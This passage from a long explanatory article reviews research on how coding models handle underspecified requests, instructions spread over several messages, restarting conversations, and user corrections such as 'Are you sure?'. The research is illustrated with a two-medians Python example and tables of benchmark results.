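| Advised on the description, then reconsidered | 56 | 49.6% |

Ordinary review solved one more task than no review. Wang and Zhang attribute this to the agent reviewing its plan while still holding the premise that made the plan look acceptable. If the agent takes "preserving" to mean only that the field still exists, it will find no mistake in the merged version of `refine`. An adviser can report the same choice as a point where the text needs changing, without first judging it wrong.

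The results fit this explanation, but each row of the table is a single run, and repeated runs of the same method varied by about three percentage points, so the order of the three middle rows could easily change. The overall gain is more certain, because over four runs the full method averaged 50.2% and the unmodified agent 44.3%. The full method also raised the scores of DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on the same tasks, by about four and six points. For GPT-5.6-Luna, it raised the cost per task from $0.64 to $0.90, less than half the cost of Self-Refine, an older method of repeated self-review that reached 46.2%.

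DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 44.4% of the tasks when it had three or more such choices to reconsider, while the unmodified agent solved 54.2%. Wang and Zhang suggest that the agent may already have built its plan around those choices.

All of this concerns agents on long tasks, and a five-line function in a chat offers fewer chances to rationalise. A chat user can still use the method, without the pretence, because the user did write the request. Asking "Before you write it, tell me what I would have to change in my request to match your plan" probably does more than asking the model to "check your work".

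### Filling a gap with a guess

When a request is underspecified, an agent can write the wrong thing without departing from anything the user stated. For example, the developer asked "could we paginate?" and got infinite scrolling. This differs from satisficing, where the agent does depart from something the user stated. Underspecified requests were a common cause of misread intentions in the agent logs.

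Models are often right to guess what a prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They left some of the requirements out of each prompt and checked whether the answers met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

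The success rate depended heavily on the kind of requirement. Models succeeded in 70.7% of cases when the requirement was about format, such as opening with a summary, but in 22.9% when it applied only under certain conditions, such as a warning when the weather may be bad. If the same holds for code, a model will usually guess that the user wants a readable function and will often miss what should happen when a list is empty.

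The models' guesses were also unstable. When the researchers changed the rest of the prompt, performance on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much as on stated ones. After a model update, large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements. A request that worked last month can therefore produce a different function today because the updated model guesses differently. The study used old models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini), and none of its tasks involved writing a program.

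Akli and colleagues measured the effect on code by deleting one requirement from each task. On HumanEval, where the request is usually a sentence or two, pass rates fell by an average of 11.8 points. On LiveCodeBench, where each problem also includes constraints, a description of the input and worked examples, they fell by only 0.9 points. Longer descriptions repeat information, so the model can recover a missing detail from another part.

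In the original version of one of their HumanEval tasks, the model must insert a number between every two consecutive elements of a list. The shortened instruction is only to insert the number into the list, which could mean at the front, at the end or anywhere else. But the prompt still includes an example in which [1, 2, 3] with the number 4 becomes [1, 4, 2, 4, 3], so the intended positions are clear. Similarly, a user who writes "for [3, 1, 2] and [10, 4] I expect 2 and 7" rules out the median of the combined lists without having to anticipate that misreading.

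### When the model should ask first

A model can also ask the user about the missing requirement, though Claude Code rarely did so in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied. The experiment with deleted requirements gives a rough estimate of how much models could gain by asking more often. A perfect question would restore the missing sentence, so the gain could be about as large as the loss from deleting it.

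| Model | Loss on HumanEval | Questions per extra correct program | Loss on LiveCodeBench | Questions per extra correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.7 points | about 10 | 4.0 points | about 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.7 points | about 10 | 1.5 points | about 67 |

The numbers of questions are estimates calculated from the losses. They assume that the model asks one question per task, always about the right detail, and gets a clear answer. In practice, more questions would be about the wrong detail or get an unclear answer, but a model that asked only when it was likely to guess wrong would need to ask far fewer. The estimates do show that asking every time is a poor policy, especially when the request already contains examples.

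Whether a particular question is worth asking depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the model's best guess is wrong, *W* the time a wrong guess costs the user, and *Q* the time it takes to read and answer the question. If the answer reliably prevents the mistake, asking pays when

*p × W > Q*

Suppose a question takes 20 seconds to answer. For a short function, the user might need 30 seconds to spot a wrong guess and correct it, so asking saves time only if the guess would be wrong more than two thirds of the time. A model shouldn't ask whether `medians` should return a pair or a list. If a wrong guess means five minutes of undoing changes across several files, the threshold falls to about 7%. The chance of guessing wrong is well above that when a user asks to paginate a list in a working application, because page numbers and infinite scrolling are both plausible and need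 different code.

*W* also includes mistakes that the user doesn't notice. A wrong return type usually causes an error within minutes, but a single median looks plausible and may end up in a report. This is a reason to ask about choices that silently change a result, even when the code is short. When an agent is working while the user is away, though, one question may stop it for hours. It would usually do better to make the choice that is easiest to reverse and state it at the end.

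Even with a patient user, there is a limit to how many questions are useful. Yang and colleagues found that models followed each stated requirement less reliably as the prompt contained more of them, with a drop of up to 19%. The answers to fifteen questions would add fifteen instructions to the prompt, and the model might then neglect the one that mattered. A user can also supply such details over several turns, but this has its own difficulties.

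A model can ask about an ambiguity only if it detects one, and disagreement between drafts is one possible signal. If a model privately writes three versions of a function and they return different results for the same input, the request is probably ambiguous. The model can then ask about that input, with a question such as "For [3, 1, 2] and [10, 4], do you want 3, or 2 and 7?" The instability that Yang and colleagues measured suggests that this could work, though every answer would take several times as much computation.

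Agreement between drafts is weaker evidence that they contain the requested function. The five models asked for two medians came from five different companies, and they all wrote the same wrong function.

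## Instructions given at the start and instructions given later

A user can add missing details in later messages without being asked. Experiments seem to disagree about how well this works. In CodeAlignBench, the test built on 228 instructions from developers, models followed an instruction more often when it came after the code than when it came with the problem. But other experiments show that models do much worse on a task when the user reveals it piece by piece than when the same information arrives in one message. Nearly all of this work uses plain chat, and only a test of secure code includes agents.

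### One instruction, before or after the code

Mehralian and colleagues collected solutions to programming-contest problems in Python, Java and JavaScript. An automatic check picked instructions that applied to each solution, so "Avoid using recursion" went only with solutions that used recursion. The models received each instruction both as a follow-up, with the problem and the existing solution, and in the first prompt, with only the problem. In the second case, the model had to solve the problem and follow the instruction at the same time.

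In all three languages, all ten models followed more instructions when they were given as follow-ups than when they were given at the start. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gain was 0.181 in Python, 0.146 in Java and 0.240 in JavaScript. The table shows GPT-5's compliance rates in Python.

| Kind of instruction | Example | In the first prompt | As a follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, speed or error handling | Use dynamic programming | 0.77 | 0.96 |
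| Structure | Avoid global variables | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Appearance | Add type annotations | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| All | | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The researchers suggest that the existing code gives the model useful context, or that one focused instruction is easier to handle than an instruction and a problem together. Both explanations are plausible, but the study design also favours follow-ups in other ways.

The instructions came from developers comparing finished solutions, and the check selected them because they fitted existing code. Some make little sense without that code. For example, "Use a more efficient algorithm" is unclear in a first prompt because there is no earlier solution to improve.

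The checking also differed. After a follow-up, the checker had both the old and new solutions, but after a first prompt it had only the new one. Some instructions, such as using more descriptive names, are easier to confirm with both versions. The checker was an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4. When GPT-5 replaced it for two of the models in Java and JavaScript, the gain from follow-ups shrank from 20–27 points to 14–20.

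These rates also measure only compliance, so replacing recursion with a loop after a follow-up request would count as a success even if the new code gave wrong answers.

### Five instructions, together or one at a time

*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added five instructions to each of about 2,200 Python tasks, such as keeping lines under a certain length or limiting the number of branches in a function. Models received either all five instructions with the task, or the task first and then one instruction per message. A program checked each instruction the same way in both settings, and the original tests showed whether the code still worked.

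The table gives results for three of the 31 models. The loss of function is the drop in the pass rate, as a share of the pass rate without instructions, so a negative number means the code passed more often with instructions.

| Tasks and model | Followed all five, together | Followed all five, one at a time | Loss of function, together | Loss of function, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday programming: GPT-5 | 34.4% | 48.5% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
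| Everyday programming: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 33.7% | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| Everyday programming: Claude 4 Opus | 46.8% | 42.1% | −2.1% | 3.8% |
| Contest problems: GPT-5 | 41.0% | 50.1% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Contest problems: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.6% | 32.8% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Contest problems: Claude 4 Opus | 35.2% | 43.7% | 9.0% | 2.3% |

On average, models followed more instructions when given them one at a time, but broke more code. For everyday tasks, the average loss of function was 5.76% with all five instructions in one prompt and 9.31% with five successive edits. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models prioritize correctness when everything is in one prompt, but focus on the new instruction when making an edit.

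There are large exceptions to these averages. Claude 4 Opus followed the instructions for everyday tasks better when it had them all at the start. On contest problems, five of the seven leading models the paper compares in detail lost less functionality with successive edits. So a user can't assume that a later edit is riskier for a particular model and task.

When Zhong and colleagues used only one instruction, sending it later raised the average compliance rate of the seven leading models by 1.3 points on everyday tasks and 7.3 points on contest problems. CodeAlignBench also uses contest problems, but its median gain in Python was 18 points. The instructions and models differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the smaller gain under identical checks suggests that part of CodeAlignBench's gain came from how its researchers selected and checked the instructions.

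#### Which of the five gets lost

Models followed the first instruction most reliably when all five were in one prompt, and the most recent one when each came in a separate message. On everyday tasks, they followed the middle instructions least reliably in both settings, although the prompts were only a few hundred tokens long.

The advantage of the most recent instruction is unsurprising because the researchers checked the code only after the last edit. The code had to keep following an instruction from the first edit through four more edits. For example, a model might shorten every line to 79 characters and later add documentation that exceeds the limit. The most important instruction is probably safest at the top of a single prompt or at the end of a series of edits.

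### A request in pieces

In these two tests, the first message always gave the model the whole programming problem. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied what happens when it doesn't. They split complete requests from existing tests into pieces they call shards. The first shard states the general aim, each later shard adds one detail, and together they contain the same information as the original request.

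A complete request for the medians function might be: "Write a Python function that takes two lists of numbers and returns the median of each list as a pair." Split up, it could become:

1. Write me a Python function that finds the median.
2. The numbers are in two lists.
3. I need a separate median for each list.
4. Return them as a pair.

After the second message, `median(a + b)` is a reasonable guess. The guess is wrong once the third message arrives, but it is still in the conversation.

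In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and phrasing it to fit the conversation. The model under test wasn't told that more information would follow. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out, so it could make several attempts.

The researchers compared this with giving everything in one message, either as the original request or as a list of the same pieces. If models do well with the list but badly over several messages, the rewording can't be the main cause of the poor results. The test covered 15 models and 600 requests for Python functions, database queries, API calls (commands that use another program's functions), arithmetic, table captions, and summaries. Each model attempted each request ten times in each of the three settings.

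All the models did worse when the request came in pieces, by an average of 39% across the six kinds of task. With the list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance. The table shows the pass rates for Python functions.

| Model | Complete request | Pieces in one list | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
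| o3 | 86.4% | 87.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
| Average of all 15 | 72.1% | 65.6% | 50.6% |

The rewording matters more for code than it does overall. The average model lost 21.5 points on code. It lost 6.5 of them even when it received the pieces as a list, and delivery over several messages accounts for the other 15.

The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

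#### Less able or less reliable

A lower average could mean that models can no longer solve the task, or that they solve it less consistently. To separate the two, the researchers looked at the spread of scores over the ten attempts at each request:

*aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores*

*unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile*

Suppose a model writes a correct function in all ten attempts when it gets the complete request, but in only six when the request comes in pieces. Its average score falls from 100 to 60 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100, but its aptitude stays at 100 because its best attempts are still perfect.

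Splitting the requests reduced aptitude by 16% on average and increased unreliability by 112%. The best and worst attempts at the same request were typically 50 points apart. Aptitude is a generous measure for code, where each attempt either passes or fails, because two correct functions in ten attempts are enough for an aptitude of 100. The small fall in aptitude therefore means that models could often still find the answer, but a user who tries once may well not get it.

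At the lowest temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became very consistent when given complete requests. Lowering the temperature hardly helped when requests came in pieces, and the models' best and worst attempts remained about 30 points apart. A tiny difference in an early reply can change the direction of the rest of the conversation.

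#### Two pieces are enough

Few users reveal one small fact per message, so the researchers also split the same task into anywhere from two to eight pieces. The loss appeared with just two pieces, and splitting the task further made little difference. This suggests that a user who forgets a single requirement and adds it in the next message risks a worse result.

This is the least certain of the main findings because it rests on only 31 requests and two models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It also doesn't apply to every kind of follow-up. In another test, the same two models translated a ten-sentence document sent two sentences at a time, and their performance didn't drop. Each message added sentences to translate but didn't change what the earlier translations should have been.

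### Do early guesses cause the loss?

Laban and colleagues propose that models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those answers when the missing details arrive. They also found that models gave the most weight to the first and last messages and that their answers became bloated as the conversation went on. These patterns fit the explanation but don't prove that the earlier replies cause the problem. A model might have as much trouble combining details from several user messages if it had written nothing in between.

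Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* by altering the earlier replies. They first repeated the split-request experiment with five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse, with losses from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then kept the user's messages from the finished conversations but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged." The same model then wrote its final answer again.

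Removing the models' earlier replies raised the average score by only 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss, which suggests that early guesses were not the whole problem. But the effect varied widely by task, with scores for API calls rising by 0.223 and scores for code falling by 0.133. Four of the five models wrote worse code without their earlier replies.

On pass-or-fail tasks, removing the replies turned 50.9% of failures into successes and 14.7% of successes into failures. Some of these changes would have happened on any second attempt, so Li and colleagues had Qwen3-14B rewrite its final answer in 40 conversations that had gone wrong, with and without its earlier replies. Removing the replies improved the average score by 0.358 more than trying again with them in place. In a separate comparison, replacing the replies with "Acknowledged.", repeated to the same length, worked as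 well as removing them, so the shorter history doesn't explain the improvement.

The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong, and let the model continue from there. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Most individual replacements didn't change the result, though, and about one in ten made it worse. The harmful replies weren't consistently near the beginning or the end, so there is no simple rule for which to delete.

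#### Why code is different

An early reply can contain a misleading guess, but it can also contain a mostly correct function. Without that draft, the model has to rebuild everything from scattered messages. The user's messages may also refer to code that is no longer there. For example, "return them as a pair" is harder to understand when "Acknowledged." has replaced the function the user was responding to. Both explanations are conjectures, because Li and colleagues didn't test why code got worse.

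Another experiment suggests the opposite. In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deleted the earlier replies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, and had it answer again. Its pass rate on the short Python tasks in HumanEval rose from 74.4% to 79.9%, or nine more tasks out of 164, which could be chance. For API calls, accuracy rose from 16.8% to 54.5%. Both groups therefore found that earlier replies can do great harm to API calls, where a wrong detail from an early attempt easily carries over into the final command. It remains unclear whether models write better code without their earlier replies.

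### Training models to handle requests in pieces

A model that can solve a task from one message already has the necessary ability, so researchers can train it on its own answers to single-message requests, a method called self-distillation. One copy of the model gets a clean version of the task, another gets the messy conversation, and training pushes the second copy's predictions towards those of the first.

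Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages. The first stage used example conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing details until it has enough information. The second stage trained each model to answer at the end of a conversation as it would have if it had received the same information in one message.

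On arithmetic problems given in pieces, the trained models reached between 92% and 100% of the scores they had before training when given everything in a single list. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 44.7% to 71.7%, compared with 71.5% for the list. After a little more training on examples, it also improved from 31.4% to 62.0% on database queries and from 45.0% to 84.9% on API calls. The conversations became up to a third shorter because the models stopped writing long answers to incomplete questions.

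The first stage, which taught the model to wait, brought Llama 3.1 8B to 55.6%, less than halfway from its starting score to its final one, partly because the model now tended to wait too much. The second stage worked best when the model practised on conversations containing its own replies. With replies from a fixed collection, it reached 60.0%. Chen and colleagues also tried four methods without training, including a system prompt telling the model to wait until it had everything. These helped little, and some made the results worse, so adding "wait until I've told you everything" to a conversation may not help much.

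Zheng and colleagues tested Python code, which that study did not. Their method compares each intermediate reply with what the model would have predicted without seeing its own earlier replies. For the final answer, the model also sees the complete request during training. When requests came in pieces, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy across arithmetic, database queries, API calls and code rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, or from 66.5% to 84.1% of its performance with complete requests.

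Code improved less, from 80.6% to 85.2%, because there was little loss to recover. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B passed 84.8% of HumanEval tasks when given the complete request. Two other small models did better when the request came in pieces, including Llama 3.1 8B, which passed 75.0% that way and 65.6% with the complete request. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the short messages make a function's requirements more explicit just before the model writes it. Laban and colleagues found larger losses for code, but they also used harder contest problems.

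The training experiments show that the loss isn't an unavoidable result of having a conversation. Training can remove much of it without a stronger teacher model, usually with little drop in performance on complete requests. The exception was the smallest model that Chen and colleagues trained, which lost 7.6 points when it received everything in one list. All of the experiments used small open models, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss remains in the latest commercial ones.

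### Correct and secure code after three messages

A function can return the right results and still be unsafe, for instance by letting someone run commands on the computer. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, tested both properties over three messages. They used GPT-4o to turn 792 complete requests into conversations of three kinds:

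- In refactoring, the first message specifies the function, and later ones ask for a clearer structure.
- In editing, the user revises the request, for example by asking for a fixed command and then deciding that the function should run any command.
- In expansion, the function gains new abilities from one message to the next.

People checked the conversations and rewrote those that had lost information or didn't match their type. All three types ended with the same core task as the original request, so the same tests applied. The table shows the share of programs that were both correct and secure.

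| Model | One message | Refactoring | Editing | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9% | 47.7% | 41.7% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 44.3% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 in the coding agent Aider | 53.0% | 43.0% | 38.8% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.0% | 26.1% |

Models' performance generally dropped least in refactoring and most in expansion. GPT-5 did slightly better in Aider than alone when given a single message, but worse in all three kinds of conversation. The two other agents, Codex and OpenHands, followed a similar pattern. They sometimes mixed up files or used a tool incorrectly, and these mistakes accumulated over the turns.

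Most of the loss came from code that didn't work. In the expansion tasks, the share of Claude Opus 4's programs that were correct and secure fell by 21 points, while the share that were correct but insecure rose only from 12.7% to 14.7%. The scoring may have contributed, because for these tasks Rawal and colleagues joined the code from all three turns before testing it, so leftovers from an early version could interfere with the final one.

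The loss came from earlier messages about the same task, not from the length of the conversation. When the researchers replaced the first two messages with requests for unrelated programs, o4-mini produced correct and secure code in 58% of cases, compared with 56.8% for a single message and 38.7% for expansion.

#### Where to put a security warning

Describing the likely security problem helped but didn't make up for the loss. In expansion, o4-mini's share of correct and secure programs rose from 30.6% to 35.5% when the warning came in the last message, but only to 32.3% when it was repeated in every message. Some models wrote secure code early on, then revised it when the warning was repeated and introduced new errors. DeepSeek-V3 did better with the repeated warning, so the last message isn't the best place for every model.

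Asking for only the changed lines has risks too. Rawal and colleagues had six models write a full program in the first turn and return only their changes in the next two. The researchers then applied those changes to the program. The share of correct and secure results fell for all six models, by 2.2 points for o3 and 20.3 for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. A small edit is easier to review, but the model has to make it fit the code left unchanged.

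The tests ran only on the final program, so they can't show when a requirement was lost. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) examines this more directly by putting 542 tasks through the same eight turns and testing whether later code still meets the earlier requirements.

### When to continue and when to start again

The effect of a later instruction depends largely on what the model was answering before it arrived. In CodeAlignBench, the existing solution answered a complete problem, and the follow-up asked for one change. Refactoring is similar, and performance dropped relatively little. When a user gives a request in pieces, the model answers each early message before the task is fully described, and the next message may make that answer wrong. The studies also measure different things. CodeAlignBench measures whether a model followed the instruction,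 while Laban and colleagues measure whether the final answer was correct. *SWE-IF* measured both and found that a later edit can improve instruction following while reducing correctness.

If the function works and the user wants a loop instead of a list comprehension, a follow-up is a good choice, though the tests are still worth rerunning afterwards. If the user has given the requirements over several messages and the code keeps going wrong, a new conversation is usually better. Laban and colleagues compared several ways of repeating the requirements on tasks involving code, database queries, API calls and arithmetic.

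| How the model received the request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| In pieces | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| In pieces, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| In pieces, with everything repeated at the end | 76.6% | 66.5% |
| All the pieces in one list, in a new conversation | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| The original complete request, in a new conversation | 93.0% | 86.8% |

Repeating everything in the same conversation helped, but starting a new conversation with the same list added another 14 points for GPT-4o and 18 for GPT-4o-mini. Both models are old, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost less than GPT-4o in the tests by Li and colleagues, so the gain from restarting is probably smaller with newer models.

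After the conversation about medians, the new message might be:

> Write a Python function that takes two lists of numbers and returns the median of each list as a pair. For [3, 1, 2] and [10, 4], return 2 and 7. Reply with only the code.

For a longer task, Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then copying the result into a new conversation. The user should read this summary before copying it, because it may present the model's guesses as requirements. It also makes sense to copy over any working code, since removing all earlier replies made code worse in four of the five models that Li and colleagues tested.

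Restarting with the same words won't help if the model mistakes the complete request for a familiar problem. Five models made this mistake in response to a first message and wrote code for one combined median. The example in the new request is more likely to prevent this mistake.

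## How a model revises after a correct correction

When a model makes a mistake, most users tell it what went wrong before they try starting a new conversation. Even when the user's correction is right, the model's revision can still be wrong. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from plain chat, with a script or another model playing the user, and none of the experiments below involves an agent that edits a project's files.

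### Four steps and four outcomes

In the medians conversation, the user has received `return median(a + b)` and replies "I asked for two medians". A good revision requires four things:

1. **Recognise what the user rejects.** They object to the single result, and not to the function's name or the lack of an explanation.
2. **Find the fault.** The expression `a + b` joins the two lists before Python computes a median.
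3. **Keep what was right.** The import, the name and the arguments should stay, and so should the limit to "only the code".
4. **Work out the consequences.** The function now returns a pair, so any code that expected a single number has to change as well. For example, `print(f"Median: {medians(a, b):.1f}")` worked with the old function and crashes with the new one.

These steps describe the job, and a model need not go through them in this order or at all. The result falls under one or more of four outcomes:

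| Outcome | Possible revision | Result for [3, 1, 2] and [10, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | `return median(a), median(b)` | 2 and 7 |
| Old error kept | `return median(sorted(a + b))` | 3 |
| New error introduced | `return median_low(a + b), median_high(a + b)` | 3 and 3 |
| Correct parts damaged | The right line, but without the import | An error message |

The old error is easy to miss when the code around it has changed. Sorting the combined list makes the line look different but has no effect, because `median` already sorts its input. The new error follows the correction literally. Python can compute a lower and an upper median of one list, so the function returns two medians, but not the ones the user wanted.

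### Three ways to correct the same mistake

The user could have pointed out the mistake in other words, and each version would have left the model with different work to do.

| Correction | What it tells the model | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| "That is wrong" | Something in the last reply is unacceptable | What is wrong, and what the user wants instead |
| "I asked for two medians" | There should be two results, as in the original request | Which two medians, and where the code fails |
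| "For [3, 1, 2] and [10, 4] I expect 2 and 7" | The right result for one input | The rule that produces it |

"That is wrong" can still lead to a correct revision, because the original request remains in the input and a capable model can compare it with the code. Giving the expected output is more useful because it rules out both 3 and "3 and 3" as outputs, and the model can check its new function against it.

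But the means of the two lists in the example are also 2 and 7, so a function that returns two means would pass. The word "medians" in the original request rules out that function, provided the model takes it into account. The user could avoid the problem by changing the first list to [9, 1, 2], which still has a median of 2 but a mean of 4.

No experiment has compared these three corrections on code. In the closest one, Tran (*Not One Belief*, 2026) asked models short factual questions and then varied only the user's next message. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, got 81 of 200 trivia questions wrong.

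| User's next message | Wrong answers fixed, out of 81 |
|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 0 |
| Says "I think that's wrong" | 12 |
| States the right answer | 57 |
| Says the model is wrong and states the right answer | 65 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from giving the model the right answer. When the objection didn't include the answer, the model fixed 12 wrong answers but also abandoned 71 of the 119 it had got right, so the fixes look more like random changes than the result of the model finding its mistakes.

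The table overstates what a correction can do for code, because a model can copy a trivia answer from the user's message but can't copy a function from a correction like "2 and 7" (unless the function just returns those two numbers). On school mathematics problems that had stayed wrong after one request to answer again, stating the right number fixed only 43.7% of the answers, compared with 10.3% for "Try again".

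Tran also tried starting a new chat for the 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice, but this fixed none of them. The result is compatible with the large gains that Laban and colleagues measured from restarting, because they restarted conversations in which the request had arrived in pieces. A new chat can remove the misleading history from such a conversation, but Tran's questions were complete from the beginning, and restarting gave the model no new information.

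#### Pointing at the fault or explaining the fix

A correction can also say where the mistake is without suggesting a fix. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 126 graduate-level science questions, with GPT-5-mini writing the feedback. Qwen2.5-7B solved 13 of them at first. After repeated feedback that only identified the faulty part, it had solved 20. When the feedback also suggested a fix, without revealing the final answer, it solved 58.

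In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in a larger model. They gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. In some runs the feedback was only "The answer is wrong!", and in others it was an explanation by GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, for some tests, the full solution. Llama 4 Maverick solved 22 of 30 problems from a difficult mathematics contest when it got explanations, compared with 14 when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

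The difference between these corrections probably matters less in a five-line function, where the mistake could be in only a few places, than in a long program, where "that is wrong" could refer to any of several hundred lines.

### When the user only asks "Are you sure?"

Many users express doubt without stating the mistake. Linguists use the term "repair" for how people deal with such trouble in a conversation. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, April 2026) examines repair in four-turn conversations in which the user asks a mathematics question, the model answers, the user questions the answer, and the model replies again.

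The researchers used three strategies for the third turn:

- "Are you sure?" gives no hint about the problem.
- "Are you sure that 12 is correct?", with the model's own answer filled in, points to the result.
- "Shouldn't it be 36?" proposes another answer. The researchers used 36 for every question because it was not the right answer to any of them.

About half of the 5,111 questions had no answer. One of these asks about rows that each contain −6 crayons. The right response is to say that the question can't be answered, just as a model should question some coding requests before writing any code. All five models got at least 85% of the answerable questions right on the first try, but none got more than 45% of the unanswerable ones right.

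The table shows what four of the models did after a wrong first answer. The ranges cover the three strategies.

| Model | Answerable: fixed | Answerable: old error kept | Unanswerable: fixed | Unanswerable: old error kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 5–10% | 72–73% | about 5–10% | 73–77% |
| Phi-4 | about 5–10% | 75–82% | about 5–10% | 77–92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–24% | 57–59% | 13–46% | 43–48% |
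| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 62–70% | under 40% | 45–52% | 44–51% |

Most of the remaining replies contained a new error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a new error when correcting 20% to 29% of its wrong answers to answerable questions. On unanswerable questions, it fixed its answer much less often after "Shouldn't it be 36?" (13%) than after the other two messages (34% to 46%).

The fifth model, Mistral 7B, depended most on the wording. On answerable questions, it fixed 62.1% of its mistakes when the user repeated its answer back to it. When the user suggested 36 as the answer, it replaced 78.9% of its wrong answers with other wrong ones.

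DeepSeek appears to revise best, but it also abandoned about a third or more of its correct answers to the answerable questions, so some of its fixes must come from a general tendency to change its answers. The percentages for answerable questions are also based on few cases, because GPT-4o made only about 70 mistakes there and Claude about 50.

None of the three messages is a full correction. The script sent them whether the answer was right or wrong, so a model that kept its answer after "Are you sure?" wasn't ignoring any information. The results still show that expressing doubt is an unreliable way to get a mistake fixed, and that an approach that works with one model may fail with another. A user who already knows that the function should return two medians can say so instead of asking whether the model is sure.

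### Resistance to clear feedback

Jiang and colleagues gave models detailed and mostly accurate feedback. The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On the contest problems, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback.

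The researchers then had o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to resistance, meaning that the feedback was clear but Claude failed to incorporate it. The share depended on the test and on whether Claude used extended thinking. o4-mini attributed most of the rest to bad feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked.

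The term "resistance" is slightly misleading because it covers both a model that ignores the feedback and one that tries to follow it but can't. In one task, the models had to multiply five-digit numbers under unfamiliar rules, and none got above 20% after ten rounds. They may well have applied every correction and then made another arithmetic error.

Some of the behaviour looks like stubbornness. On multiple-choice questions, models often stayed with the same one or two wrong choices for several rounds, even though they could have worked through the options.

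Jiang and colleagues tested possible reasons why models resist correction and mostly ruled them out. Models that were more confident in their first answer didn't resist more, and neither familiar topics nor longer solutions made a consistent difference. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Making the output more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any the model had already tried worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the target. A user can imitate this by listing the failed attempts, but a model may ignore the list, whereas the researchers' program removed repeated answers automatically.

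#### The model's own answer in the conversation

One possible cause is that the model can see its earlier answer, identified as its own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). A model chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy, and then gave a final answer. In half the trials, the researchers hid the model's first answer from it.

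Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the model received advice that contradicted its first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. The difference disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when the first answer was visible.

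Copying doesn't explain the effect. In an easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when shown its own correct answer.

Gemma and GPT-4o also gave contradicting advice more weight than its stated accuracy justified. Gemma's confidence fell by 2.6 times as much as probability theory prescribes when its answer was hidden, and by twice as much as prescribed when the answer was visible. So a model can favor its first answer too much and still overreact to objections. Whether it changes its answer depends on how sure it was and how strong the objection is.

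A user might exploit this by pasting the faulty function into a new chat as somebody else's code and asking what is wrong with it. The study didn't test that approach, and choosing between two latitudes is very different from debugging a function, but it is easy to try.

#### Old values and old answers

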